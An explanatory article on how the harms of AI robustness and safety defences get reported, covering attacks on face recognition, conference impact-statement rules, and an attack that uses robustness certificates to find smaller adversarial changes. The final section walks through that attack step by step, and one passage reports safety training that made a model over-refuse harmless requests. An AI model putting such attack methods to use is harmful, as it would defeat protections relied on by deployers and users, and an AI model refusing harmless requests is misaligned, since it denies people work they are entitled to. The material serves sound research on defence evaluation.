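# Reporting the Harms of AI Safety and Robustness Methods

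## What a defence is and which of its harms can be reported

In machine learning, a defence is any method meant to make an AI system safer or harder to attack. Examples include training methods that stop disguises from fooling a face recogniser, mathematical guarantees about a model's answers, and filters that keep a chatbot from explaining how to make poison. A defence can do harm by failing while seeming to work, by making some other property of the system worse, or by working as intended and so protecting a system that hurts people. Researchers have measured all three kinds of harm, but papers that introduce defences often omit them.

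### Basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) describes a well-known case in which an attacker wears eyeglass frames printed with a computed pattern, and a face-recognition system identifies the wearer as someone else. Such attacks still work. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) presents a physical patch that, in most cases, made a state-of-the-art recogniser rate the wearer as more similar to strangers than to the right person.

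A threat model sets out what an attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds one for face recognition from four parts: the kind of alteration (faint noise, glasses, stickers, a mask), the attacker's knowledge of the system, the goal (to pass as anyone else, or as one chosen person), and whether the attacker can compute a fresh pattern for every photo. An attack's success depends heavily on these details. Against one recogniser, stickers succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew the neural network's design, but 1% when the attacker knew only the training photos.

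A system's attack surface is every point where someone can attack it. For a police face recogniser, it includes the training photos, the camera image, the stored model and the officer who reads the match. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of defences and risks, distinguishes several types of attack, including those that alter inputs, those that plant bad records in the training data, and those that copy a model by collecting its answers.

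Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to answer them correctly. At each step, a program searches for the small change to a training photo that most worsens the model's answer, then adjusts the model to answer correctly for the changed photo. A developer might let the search change each pixel's brightness by a few levels.

A certificate is a proof that changing an input by less than a stated amount, called the certified radius, cannot alter the model's answer. If a recogniser labels a photo "Alice" and the photo has a certificate, no attacker who stays within the radius can change the answer to "Bob". As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*, the certificate does not prove that the answer is correct. If an attacker had already doctored a photo of Bob so that the model answered "Alice", that wrong answer could have a certificate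 too.

Defences for language models include safety training and filters. Safety training is further training in which examples and ratings teach a model to refuse certain requests. A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. If someone asks a chatbot for a nerve-agent recipe, the model should refuse, and if it does not, the filter should block the answer. Either defence can also block a harmless question, such as how to "kill" a frozen program. When the model itself refuses a harmless question, this is called over-refusal.

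An impact statement is an author's account, in or with a paper, of the good and bad effects the work may have on society. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required one with every submission in 2020, covering both positive and negative outcomes, as Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) recount in *Adversarial for Good?* Statements about similar work can differ greatly, as two papers on certificates show. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calls progress in the field a potential "double-edged sword", because partial guarantees could bring models into self-driving cars and air traffic control too early. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reports no foreseeable negative impact, on the grounds that the work makes existing safety tools more efficient.

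Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a flaw, then publishing it after an agreed time. For example, a tester who discovers that printed glasses unlock other people's phones would write to the phone's maker, wait for the update and then publish. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that exploits certificates. Its impact statement appeals to a consensus among security researchers that responsible disclosure of attacks makes systems safer.

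### One face recogniser, three harms

One example is a face-recognition classifier, which identifies the person in a photo from a fixed list of names. The measurements below come from several teams and several such models, so they don't give an overall assessment of any single system, but they show how each harm can arise from much the same defence.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained a face-recognition model on 1,900 photos of 38 people in varied lighting and tested it on 514 other photos of the same people. Without a defence, the model identified the person in 98.25% of the test photos. When an attacker could shift each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, accuracy fell to 2.92%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack to 77.63%, while accuracy on unaltered photos fell only slightly,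 to 96.69%.

**Failure under attack.** That result applies to one threat model, in which the attacker adds faint noise across the whole image. Eyeglass frames fall outside it because they cover only a small part of the face, where the attacker can change the pixels drastically. Wu and colleagues tried ordinary adversarial training against the frames, on a face recogniser for ten people. The most resistant version got under 40% of photos right under strong attack, and its accuracy on ordinary photos had dropped below 70%. So they changed the threat model and trained on faces with a rectangle of worst-case noise pasted over them, and this defence held against the glasses.

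The rectangle method did not protect against every attack. Tong and colleagues retrained five recognisers with it and then tested them against simulated face masks covered in a computed grid of colours. The masks succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five. Against the fifth, retraining cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24%, but it was considerably less effective against glasses and stickers.

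A defence can also fail when an attacker adapts a familiar kind of attack to it, which is called an adaptive attack. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports tests of printed shirts and trousers on software that detects people in camera images. Against an adversarially trained detector, a pattern designed without considering the defence succeeded in 5.47% of cases, while one optimised against that defence succeeded in 76.56%. Testing only the first pattern would have understated the attack's success rate by a factor of about fourteen.

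A defence can have a **side effect** even when attackers keep to faint noise and the defence holds. Song and colleagues found that their defended recogniser leaked more about its training photos than an undefended one. They used membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker takes a photo, adds the kind of noise the defence should resist, and checks how confident the model remains in the right name. Adversarial training makes the model's answers stable under this noise for photos it trained on, but only partly for new ones. The defended recogniser got 99% of altered training photos right, against 77.63% of altered test photos, so high confidence is a sign that the photo was in the training set.

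With training and test photos equally likely, the best guesses were right 55.85% of the time for the undefended model and 68.83% for the defended one. Song and colleagues express this as an advantage over a coin toss, 2 × (accuracy − 50%), which rose from 11.70% to as much as 37.66%. They chose the confidence threshold that worked best for the attacker, so a real attacker might do somewhat worse. The leak would matter more for a hospital's training set, where membership identifies someone as a former patient, than for a laboratory set of 38 faces, where it gives away very little.

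Defences can harm properties other than privacy. In the studies that Duddu and colleagues survey, adversarial training also widened the gaps in accuracy between classes and made models easier to copy.

**Protection of a harmful system.** A defence that works and has no notable side effects can still do harm, depending on what the system it protects is used for. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) point out in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that a face recogniser cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against masks works on both. They sketch an escalation in which protesters go from masks to patterned clothing to printed glasses, while a surveillance state hardens its software at each step and finally turns to iris scans or gait recognition. They conceded that this might sound far-fetched, but face recognition at protests no longer does.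 In May 2026, London's police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, on the approaches to an anti-immigration march, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, measured how much protection people can lose to such a defence. They studied Fawkes and LowKey, free tools that subtly alter people's photos before they post them. A company that scrapes the altered photos and trains on them should end up with a recogniser that fails on ordinary pictures of those people. In a test with photos of 530 celebrities, a standard recogniser misidentified people who used the tools 55–77% of the time, against 8% for people without protection. The team then ran the same public tools on other people's photos and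 trained the recogniser to treat altered and unaltered versions alike. This is similar to adversarial training but easier, because the alterations don't change in response to the model. After this training, the error rate for people who had used the tools was no higher than for the average person.

This makes the developer's recogniser more robust, but it ends the protection of the people in the photos, who cannot restore it because they no longer control the scraped pictures. The defence is only partly to blame, because a newer recogniser, built on OpenAI's CLIP image model with no knowledge of the tools, also defeated both of them. A company could have waited for that recogniser instead of using the defence. Wearable disguises are also less practical than the protest scenario suggests. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that they often need special fabrication, equipment or a separate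 computation for each wearer.

People also disagree about whether the protected system is harmful. According to Reuters, London's police credit live facial recognition with helping them make around 2,500 arrests of wanted people since the start of 2024. They count 10 false alerts in more than 3 million faces scanned over a year, none of which led to an arrest. In the United States, the American Civil Liberties Union knew of 14 wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition by April 2026. One was of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in a state she had never visited, according to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026). Her case began with a false match to someone who looked like her, which resistance to adversarial examples would not have prevented. A buyer could easily confuse such resistance with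 protection against ordinary errors. The impact statement in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* warns of this confusion, and of the mistaken belief that a robust system is safe to deploy.

### Who can report a harm, and who needs to know

Authors know their method and can be the first to test it under attack, before they publish. They can also test it again later. Two of the rectangle defence's three authors, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, were on the team that reported two years later how badly it did against masks. Outside testers are still useful, because an attacker needs only one route that the author did not think of.

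Side effects are harder for an author to foresee because they appear in properties the defence was not meant to affect. Song and colleagues found the privacy loss by testing six defences that other researchers had designed for a different purpose. They could not measure the leak from a particular commercial model, because that requires knowing which records were in the training set, and often only the developer knows.

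When the harm lies in how a system is used, the author of a general method may not know who the users are, but a vendor knows its customers. Albert, Penney and colleagues want vendors to check customers' human-rights records and to refuse to harden systems against, for example, protesters under an authoritarian government. They also want engineers to ask what customers do with the products they secure. They admit that voluntary commitments have a poor record with spyware makers. Without such checks, the harm becomes known through the people who suffer it, usually late. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongly arrested man's lawsuit against a detective go ahead. According to the complaint, the police department's own policy allowed a face match only as a lead. If that is right,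 the detective did not act on a warning the department already had in writing.

Deployers need to hear about failures in a form that reaches whoever acts on the model's output. They also need to hear early because, as Cullen and colleagues worry, a deployer who trusts a certificate may see no need for any other protection. Users of a privacy tool need to know when a new recogniser defeats it, because some of them may have posted photos they would otherwise have kept private.

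Membership inference can harm or help the people in the training data. The attack that exposes a hospital patient could also let someone find out that a face-recognition company trained on their picture. Albert, Penney and colleagues observe that this may decide whether that person can take the company to court. A measurement of how much the leak changed is much more useful to both people than a bare statement that privacy got worse.

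Who has to do this work depends on whether people presume a defence beneficial until someone shows otherwise. Albert, Delano and colleagues read 88 impact statements from NeurIPS 2020 papers on attacks and defences and judged that 62 treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for. On that assumption, the author of a defence needs to provide no further evidence, and the work of showing harm falls to an outside tester without the training data or to someone the police have already arrested. But the opposite assumption could delay a defence that raises accuracy under attack from 2.92% to 77.63% while its author looks for side effects that may turn out to be small.

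## What conferences ask authors to report, and what robustness papers say

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly through conferences, so a conference can require them to write about a defence's harms before anyone deploys it. NeurIPS has had such a rule, in changing forms, since 2020. The rule covers defences as well as attacks, but most of its examples concern misuse. A team that read the impact statements of robustness papers from 2020 found that about half named no negative impact.

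### From a compulsory statement to a checklist

In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS told authors to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes" in their compulsory impact statements, which did not count towards the page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical or general could opt out, using wording supplied by the conference, by stating that the work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". It was less clear what would happen to a paper with a poor statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds.

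This version of the rule lasted one year, until the 2021 programme chairs replaced the statement with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The checklist also covered reproducibility, research ethics and limitations. Its question on impact mentioned only negative effects: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The chairs told authors that answering "no" was sometimes fine and was not a ground for rejection.

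They also began counting the discussion of impacts toward the page limit, which they raised from eight pages to nine. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) notes that nothing stops authors from using the extra page for something else. A paragraph on the harms of a defence now takes up space that could go to another experiment showing that the defence works.

The 2026 rules keep this arrangement. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its handbook that they need no section called "broader impacts" but "should still consider any potential negative societal impacts" of their work, and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. Every author must complete the checklist. Accepted papers must also include it in their final version, which was optional in 2021.

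The handbook contains a code of ethics that could apply to most of the harms a defence can do. Under it, authors should consider whether a technology could hurt people through its "direct application, side effects, or potential misuse", and separate entries cover security, surveillance, discrimination and human rights. An author with a defence in mind would find prompts to consider uneven accuracy between groups of people and the use of a hardened face recogniser at a protest. But the code gives no example of harm caused by a defence. In its guidance for a separate track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) mentions safety guardrails as a case that may need an ethics review. The concern there is that researchers might release child-safety test data without access controls, not what the guardrail might do to users.

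Under the written rules, reviewers may ask for a revision or recommend rejection if a paper doesn't discuss the dual-use implications of its method, meaning its potential for harmful as well as beneficial use. The handbook lists this omission as an example of a clear ethics problem.

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, similarly tells authors to consider possible harms "through intended use or misuse" (ICML, 2024). Intended use is important for defences because a defence that protects a harmful system causes harm when it works as intended. But ICML's paper template also offers a stock statement for work whose consequences are already familiar, which says that the work may have many consequences for society but that the authors feel none needs highlighting. A paper on a new form of adversarial training could truthfully include that statement, and readers would learn nothing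 about the method from it.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language technology, has made authors' checklist answers public. The organisers of ACL Rolling Review, its shared review system, announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that accepted papers would include their completed checklists as appendices, starting with that year's EMNLP conference. Previously, the checklists were used only in review, where a misleading answer could already get a paper rejected. The organisers hope authors will think harder about answers that other researchers can see. Readers can now also compare those answers with what the paper measured.

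### Defences as a form of mitigation

The guidance to the NeurIPS checklist gives "providing defenses in addition to attacks" as an example of how authors can reduce the harm a paper might do, and ACL Rolling Review repeats the phrase in its own guidance. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) told reviewers to expect defences or other mitigations with a new attack, "as is standard in computer security". Under the 2026 code, authors who expose a flaw in a system should also follow the owner's disclosure procedure.

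This advice is sensible for many attacks. Someone who publishes a sticker design that makes self-driving cars misread stop signs should, if possible, also publish a way to stop it from working. But the advice is based on the assumption that the attack is the harmful part and the defence is the remedy, so an author who presents only a defence could reasonably conclude that they have already provided the mitigation.

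The advice also gives an odd result for Fawkes and LowKey, tools that alter people's photos to disrupt face recognition. They are technically attacks, because they poison a recogniser's training data. If their makers had followed the advice, they would have published a way for face-recognition companies to defeat the tools.

A researcher who finds harm in an existing defence may have no remedy to offer. In 2026 NeurIPS asked authors to label their papers by type, including "negative results", and told reviewers that a paper of this type need not include a way to mitigate the problem it reports (NeurIPS, 2026). So someone who discovers that a popular defence leaks private data can report this without offering a better defence. The result must still matter a lot and contradict what people commonly believe. A modest side effect that everyone half expected would probably not qualify, even if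 nobody had measured it before.

### Ninety-one robustness papers from 2020

The closest look at what researchers write in attack and defence papers is still the study of NeurIPS 2020 papers by Albert and colleagues. They used a program to search the titles of 1,918 accepted papers for "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" or "attack", and excluded "generative adversarial", which is the name of a different technique. This left 154 papers. They inspected each one and kept the 91 that dealt with attempts to interfere with a model's working, including adversarial examples, poisoned training data, copied models and defences against all of these. They excluded attacks on the privacy of training data, such as membership inference.

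A search by title misses some relevant papers. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* appeared at the same conference, and its impact statement warns of harms from certificates. Its title contains none of the search terms, so it isn't on the list of 91. One more candid statement would hardly change the totals, but the search may have missed others.

The study's four authors labelled the statements themselves. They first read most of the 16 "spotlight" papers, which reviewers had scored highly, and noted recurring assumptions. Two of these became labels, one for statements that assume AI systems should resist attack whatever their purpose, and one for statements that cast attackers as bad and defenders as good. The team dropped a third label, for the assumption that technology is neutral, because they could not judge it reliably. All four labelled every spotlight paper, and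 two of them, chosen at random, labelled each of the other 75. They discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement. The other three had only a comment that the work was theoretical or had no foreseeable consequences for society. These are the team's counts for the 88 statements:

| What the coders looked for | Yes | No | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
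| Mainly restates conclusions or future work | 58 | 30 | – |
| Names no negative impact | 43 | 45 | – |
| Names a security harm | 23 | 65 | – |
| Names another harm to society | 13 | 75 | – |
| Names a harm from the wider field | 13 | 75 | – |
| Names an environmental harm | 5 | 83 | – |
| Discusses the paper's limitations | 22 | 66 | – |
| Gives examples of applications | 36 | 52 | – |
| Cites other work | 28 | 60 | – |
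| Discusses the ethics of doing the research | 5 | 83 | – |
| Treats robustness as good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Casts attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

The harms that authors named often came from attacks. Security was the most common category, where the usual worry was that someone would misuse a published attack. The team did not count how many statements named a harm caused by a defence, but there were at most 45 and probably far fewer.

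Of the 73 statements the coders could classify, 62 (85%) treated robustness as good in itself. The other 11 often said that whether robustness is good depends on the system. One of these, from a paper on a method for making groups of models more robust, said that no such technique can be confined to beneficial applications. The result about attackers and defenders is less informative, because 42 statements contained nothing the coders could use to classify them.

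The two labels warrant some caution. Two of the four coders had already co-written *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which argues that robust systems can serve oppressive governments, so they already had a view on the question. The coders also derived the labels from some of the papers they later counted, and they did not publish a figure for how often they disagreed. An author writing a single paragraph may also leave out doubts about robustness. The simpler counts, such as the 43 statements that list no negative impact, leave less room for interpretation.

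Those counts cover only the impact statements. A paper that reported in its results that a defence lowered accuracy by five points, but did not repeat this in its impact statement, could still be counted as naming no negative impact.

Albert and colleagues also recorded who paid for the work. Thirty-two of the 91 papers had military funding and 28 had industry funding, with some overlap. Authors generally did not discuss how their funding might affect the work's impact.

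### How the rest of the conference compares

Robustness researchers might have been as brief as everyone else. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The researchers judged that 185 papers, or about 10%, had in effect opted out. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications.

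By comparison, three of the 91 robustness papers (3%) had no statement. The two teams used different rules for what counted as a statement, so some of this gap may not be real. Still, there is no sign that robustness researchers avoided the requirement more than others did, though two thirds of them mainly restated their conclusions or plans for future work.

To compare positive and negative content, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms in the statements. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive", 3.6 of "negative", 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call this a crude measure, since an author can write that a method will help hospitals without using any word for "positive". At least one synonym of "negative" appeared in 80% of statements, but a statement can include such a word without naming a harm, so this figure isn't comparable to the 45 of 88 robustness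 statements that named one.

Nanayakkara and colleagues give a better comparison, because they read the statements. Robustness or reliability came up in 64 of the 300 statements they randomly sampled from 2020. Authors presented robustness as a merit of their work, or the lack of it as a limitation. They were more ambivalent about other technical merits. Some wrote that greater efficiency could harm privacy or enable more surveillance, and one team warned that easier image generation could help people make harmful deepfakes. The study reports no such warning about robustness. Although Nanayakkara and colleagues were not looking for this pattern, it supports the finding that most authors saw robustness as good in itself.

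A separate impact statement became voluntary in 2021. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the papers accepted in 2021 for five phrases, including "broader impact" and "negative impact", and found a discussion of impacts in 768 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of authors had made at least some attempt to discuss impacts.

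The exact size of the fall is uncertain. Liu and colleagues checked their search by reading 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match, and found no discussion of impacts in any of them. But a sample that small could easily turn up none even if one in ten of the unmatched papers discussed impacts. If the share were one in five, which is barely consistent with the sample, nearly half of all papers would have discussed their impacts, which would still be a large drop.

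They then analysed 231 of the statements in detail. Many authors attributed the harm to something outside their own work. They blamed malicious users in 33 statements and warned against using the method in the wrong setting in 41. In another 18, they claimed that theoretical work has no impact on society. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in 26 statements, and in five they carried one out.

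When a paper presents a defence, the users to consider are usually well-intentioned, such as a hospital that deploys a robust model that leaks data, or a company whose filter blocks harmless questions. Liu and colleagues recommend that authors also consider the harm such users could cause. In one of the statements they quote, the authors do identify a danger in a safety method, which is that verification (proving facts about how a neural network behaves) exposes flaws that an attacker could exploit.

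Ethics reviewers can ask for what authors leave out. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021. Reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the reviews, most often further discussion or documentation, and recommended steps towards reducing a harm in 26. One reviewer wrote that a paper demonstrating a privacy attack would ideally have included a defence, in line with the conference's advice. Authors who replied were generally willing to accept at least some of the suggestions. But the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private, so the process may have been harsher than the public reviews suggest.

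### Papers from 2024 to 2026

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2024, 2025 or 2026, either for robustness papers or for NeurIPS as a whole. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 of an AI assistant that vets authors' checklist answers, but it doesn't count the harms they reported. Ashurst and colleagues expected monitoring to become harder once authors could discuss impacts anywhere in a paper. The 2020 figures are therefore the most recent for robustness research, and they predate the safety training and filters of today's chatbots. Practice may have improved or worsened since.

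A few papers from 2026 show how differently authors can handle harm reporting, but not how common each approach is. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* argues that making safety tools more efficient has no foreseeable negative impact. This argument holds only if the tools themselves do no harm.

Other papers report harms in their results. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a kind of safety training in which a model learns from safe answers that it wrote itself. Its main safety measure is the average of four rates, three for harmful answers on different tests and one for over-refusal on a set of harmless requests, and a lower average is better. On a model with 4 billion parameters, a rival method called DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers on all three tests but raised over-refusal from 0.8% to 32%, so the average worsened from 22.58 to 26.11. The same table includes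 the harms of the paper's own method. On the smallest model, over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 6.4% and the average reasoning score fell by about one point.

Developers can use a limited set of tests to forecast how badly a model will fail once it is in wide use, but the forecast may be far too optimistic. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) presents a way to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. This could backfire, because a model can also match a pessimistic forecast by failing more badly. The paper explains this risk and describes the change to the training that discourages it.

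They also disclose that one example makes their method look better than it typically does. In that figure, training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 5.2. They explain in the caption that they chose this case because its initial error was large, and that the median improvement over all 40 cases was 3.3. A search for phrases like "negative impact" could miss this kind of reporting, which is more useful to a deployer than most impact statements.

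### Objections to the requirement

Authors can often measure the side effects of their methods, as Song and colleagues did with the privacy leak from adversarial training. Some critics doubt that computer scientists can say anything useful about the effects of their work on society, and Nanayakkara and colleagues cite the worry that impact statements will be closer to "speculative fiction". This is a fair concern about uses far in the future, such as which governments will adopt a general method and what they will do with it, but it applies much less to side effects.

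In a related defence, authors in the 2021 sample argued that their paper shared the problems of its subfield and added no new ones. Some ethics reviewers accepted this as a reason not to reject a paper. Liu and colleagues suggest that authors start with the problems specific to their own paper and then say which ones are general. Otherwise, every paper on adversarial training could leave the privacy leak for other papers to report.

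In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS 2020, respondents also described the broader impact statement as a burden. Yet most had spent less than two hours on it, and just under half had spent less than one. Two hours is little compared with the work behind a typical paper, but it is also too little to test a defence for side effects. Requiring authors to measure side effects would produce better information, but it would also make the complaint about burden much more reasonable. The same is true of longer forms such as X-Risk Sheets, which ask about a project's effect on catastrophic risks.

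Stock phrases are perhaps the most visible problem. In 2020, some authors copied the conference's own sentence about having no foreseeable consequences and gave no reason. Ashurst and colleagues argue that authors had little reason to do more than the minimum because the statement was compulsory but did not have to meet any standard of quality. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that writing the statement can even be counterproductive, because an author who writes that all the harms are outside their control may come to believe it more firmly.

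Ashurst and colleagues reply that one year with little guidance was not a fair test. Three quarters of theory papers included a real statement, although NeurIPS had made it optional for very theoretical work. Some members of the GPT-3 team contributed mainly by analysing the model's possible harms. More specific questions would probably help too. Authors can answer "Did you discuss any negative impacts?" with a stock phrase, but "How much does the defence reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs?" is difficult to answer without a number.

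Disclosing harms may hurt a paper's chances of acceptance. An author who admits that a defence leaks private data gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper that they wouldn't have if the author had never checked. Since 2021, NeurIPS has tried to address this by instructing reviewers that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations and negative impacts. In 2026, the instruction appears both in the general advice to reviewers and on the review form, next to the question about limitations.

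No one knows whether reviewers follow it. The studies of impact statements cover only accepted papers, so they can't show whether candid papers get rejected more often. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, and it could test this by showing some reviewers a paper with a paragraph about the defence's side effects and others the same paper without it.

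## How publishing a robustness certificate can help an attacker

A developer who can certify a model's answer has good reason to publish the certificate with it, so that users know how much tampering the answer can withstand. But an attacker can use the same information. *Et Tu Certifications*, which Andrew Cullen and four co-authors presented at ICML in 2024, introduces an attack that uses certificates to guide its search for changes that fool the model. The attack usually fooled certified models with smaller changes than other attacks needed, although on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, it also failed more often than its main rival. The certificates remain valid because they only cover changes within the certified radius, and the attack works outside it.

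### How randomised smoothing produces a certificate

Most of the tests concerned randomised smoothing, which can certify the answers of almost any classifier, however large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the version that later papers build on. For a face recogniser that receives a photo, it goes like this:

1. A program makes many copies of the photo and adds random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a bell curve whose width, σ, the developer chooses. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, the copies look very grainy.
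2. The recogniser labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the likely winner, say "Alice", and another 100,000 to estimate its share.
3. The count is only a sample, so the program calculates a lower bound on Alice's true share and an upper bound on the share of the runner-up, "Bob". If about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies come out as Alice, her share is at least 0.9, with a 0.1% chance of error. Bob's share can then be at most 0.1.
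4. The program puts the two bounds into a formula for the certified radius. If the top share might be below one half, it abstains.

The formula is:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(lower bound on the top share) − Φ⁻¹(upper bound on the second share))

The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹, gives the point on the standard bell curve below which a given share of the area lies. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ at 0.5, the radius is (0.5/2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)), or about 0.64.

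This is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. An attacker could reach 0.64 by changing one pixel by 163 of 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by about 16 levels each.

The guarantee works because altering the photo moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. After a small move, the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so Alice's share can't fall far. In the worst case, a change of length d lowers it from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ turns a position on the curve back into a share. At d = 0.64, Alice's share could fall to one half, and Bob's could equal it.

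Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because for any change longer than the radius, some classifier with the same shares would give a different answer. But a real classifier is rarely the worst case, so the shortest change that produces a wrong answer is often noticeably longer than the radius.

On ImageNet, the model classified 67% of unaltered test photos correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Certifying one photo took 110 seconds. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) applies the method to safety filters that judge text and images together, and *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks.

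### What the radius tells an attacker

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) remark in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that some measures for managing risk can themselves be sources of risk. The number that a robustness certificate reports helps to manage risk, but it can also help an attacker.

Suppose an attacker wants to stop the recogniser from identifying Alice in her photo while changing the photo as little as possible. The attacker knows σ and can calculate how each pixel affects the shares. If the photo's radius is 0.64, no smaller change will work. The attacker therefore finds the direction that most quickly narrows the gap between the top two shares, and changes the photo in that direction by slightly more than the radius. If the answer is still "Alice", the attacker obtains a certificate for the altered photo and repeats the process from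 there. The attacker also keeps the earlier certificates, to avoid trying photos that they have already ruled out.

Once the answer changes to "Bob", the attacker can use the certificate to make the change to the photo smaller. Say the altered photo is 1.0 away from the original and the wrong answer has a certified radius of 0.1. Every photo within 0.1 of the altered one also gets the answer "Bob", so the attacker can move almost 0.1 back towards the original without risk of losing the wrong answer. This cuts the total change to just over 0.9. The attacker then gets a new certificate and repeats the step.

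*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already used the certified radius around a wrong answer to measure how strong an attack was. Cullen and his co-authors then used that radius to shrink the attack's change to the input.

Once the attack finds a wrong answer, it stays with that label. If it finds "Bob" first, it misses "Carol", even if "Carol" was closer to the original photo. It also looks for wrong answers that have their own certificate, because an operator might inspect an answer whose radius is zero.

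### How much smaller the changes were

The team attacked smoothed models trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photos in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photos in a thousand classes). They used only images the model had labelled correctly. For comparison, they ran four established attacks. The strongest was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the image in the direction that most increases the model's error. They tuned their own attack and PGD to make the smallest changes, relative to the certified radius, that still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Where an attack couldn't reach 90%, they used its most successful settings.

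| Images | σ | Success, certificate attack | Success, PGD | Median change, certificate attack | Median change, PGD | Certificate attack made the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 73% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 92% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 84% |
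| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 63% |

On the first two sets the advantage is consistent but modest. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it is roughly the difference between changing 100 pixels by 21 levels and changing them by 23. The paper uses the length of a change as a stand-in for how noticeable it is, but reports no test with human viewers. The difference in speed may matter more to an attacker. The attack takes about half a second per image, compared with 2.2 seconds for PGD, and on ImageNet it takes 4.5 seconds, compared with 51.

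The evidence is weakest for ImageNet, where the certificate attack's advantage appears largest, because the medians cover only successful attacks. At σ = 1.0, the certificate attack's median of 1.43 comes from the 52% of photos on which it succeeded, which were probably the easier ones, while PGD's 3.42 comes from 91%. The paper also gives each change as a multiple of the photo's certified radius, which partly corrects for this. By that measure, the medians were 2.57 for the certificate attack and 2.88 for PGD, so the gap shrinks from 58% to 11%.

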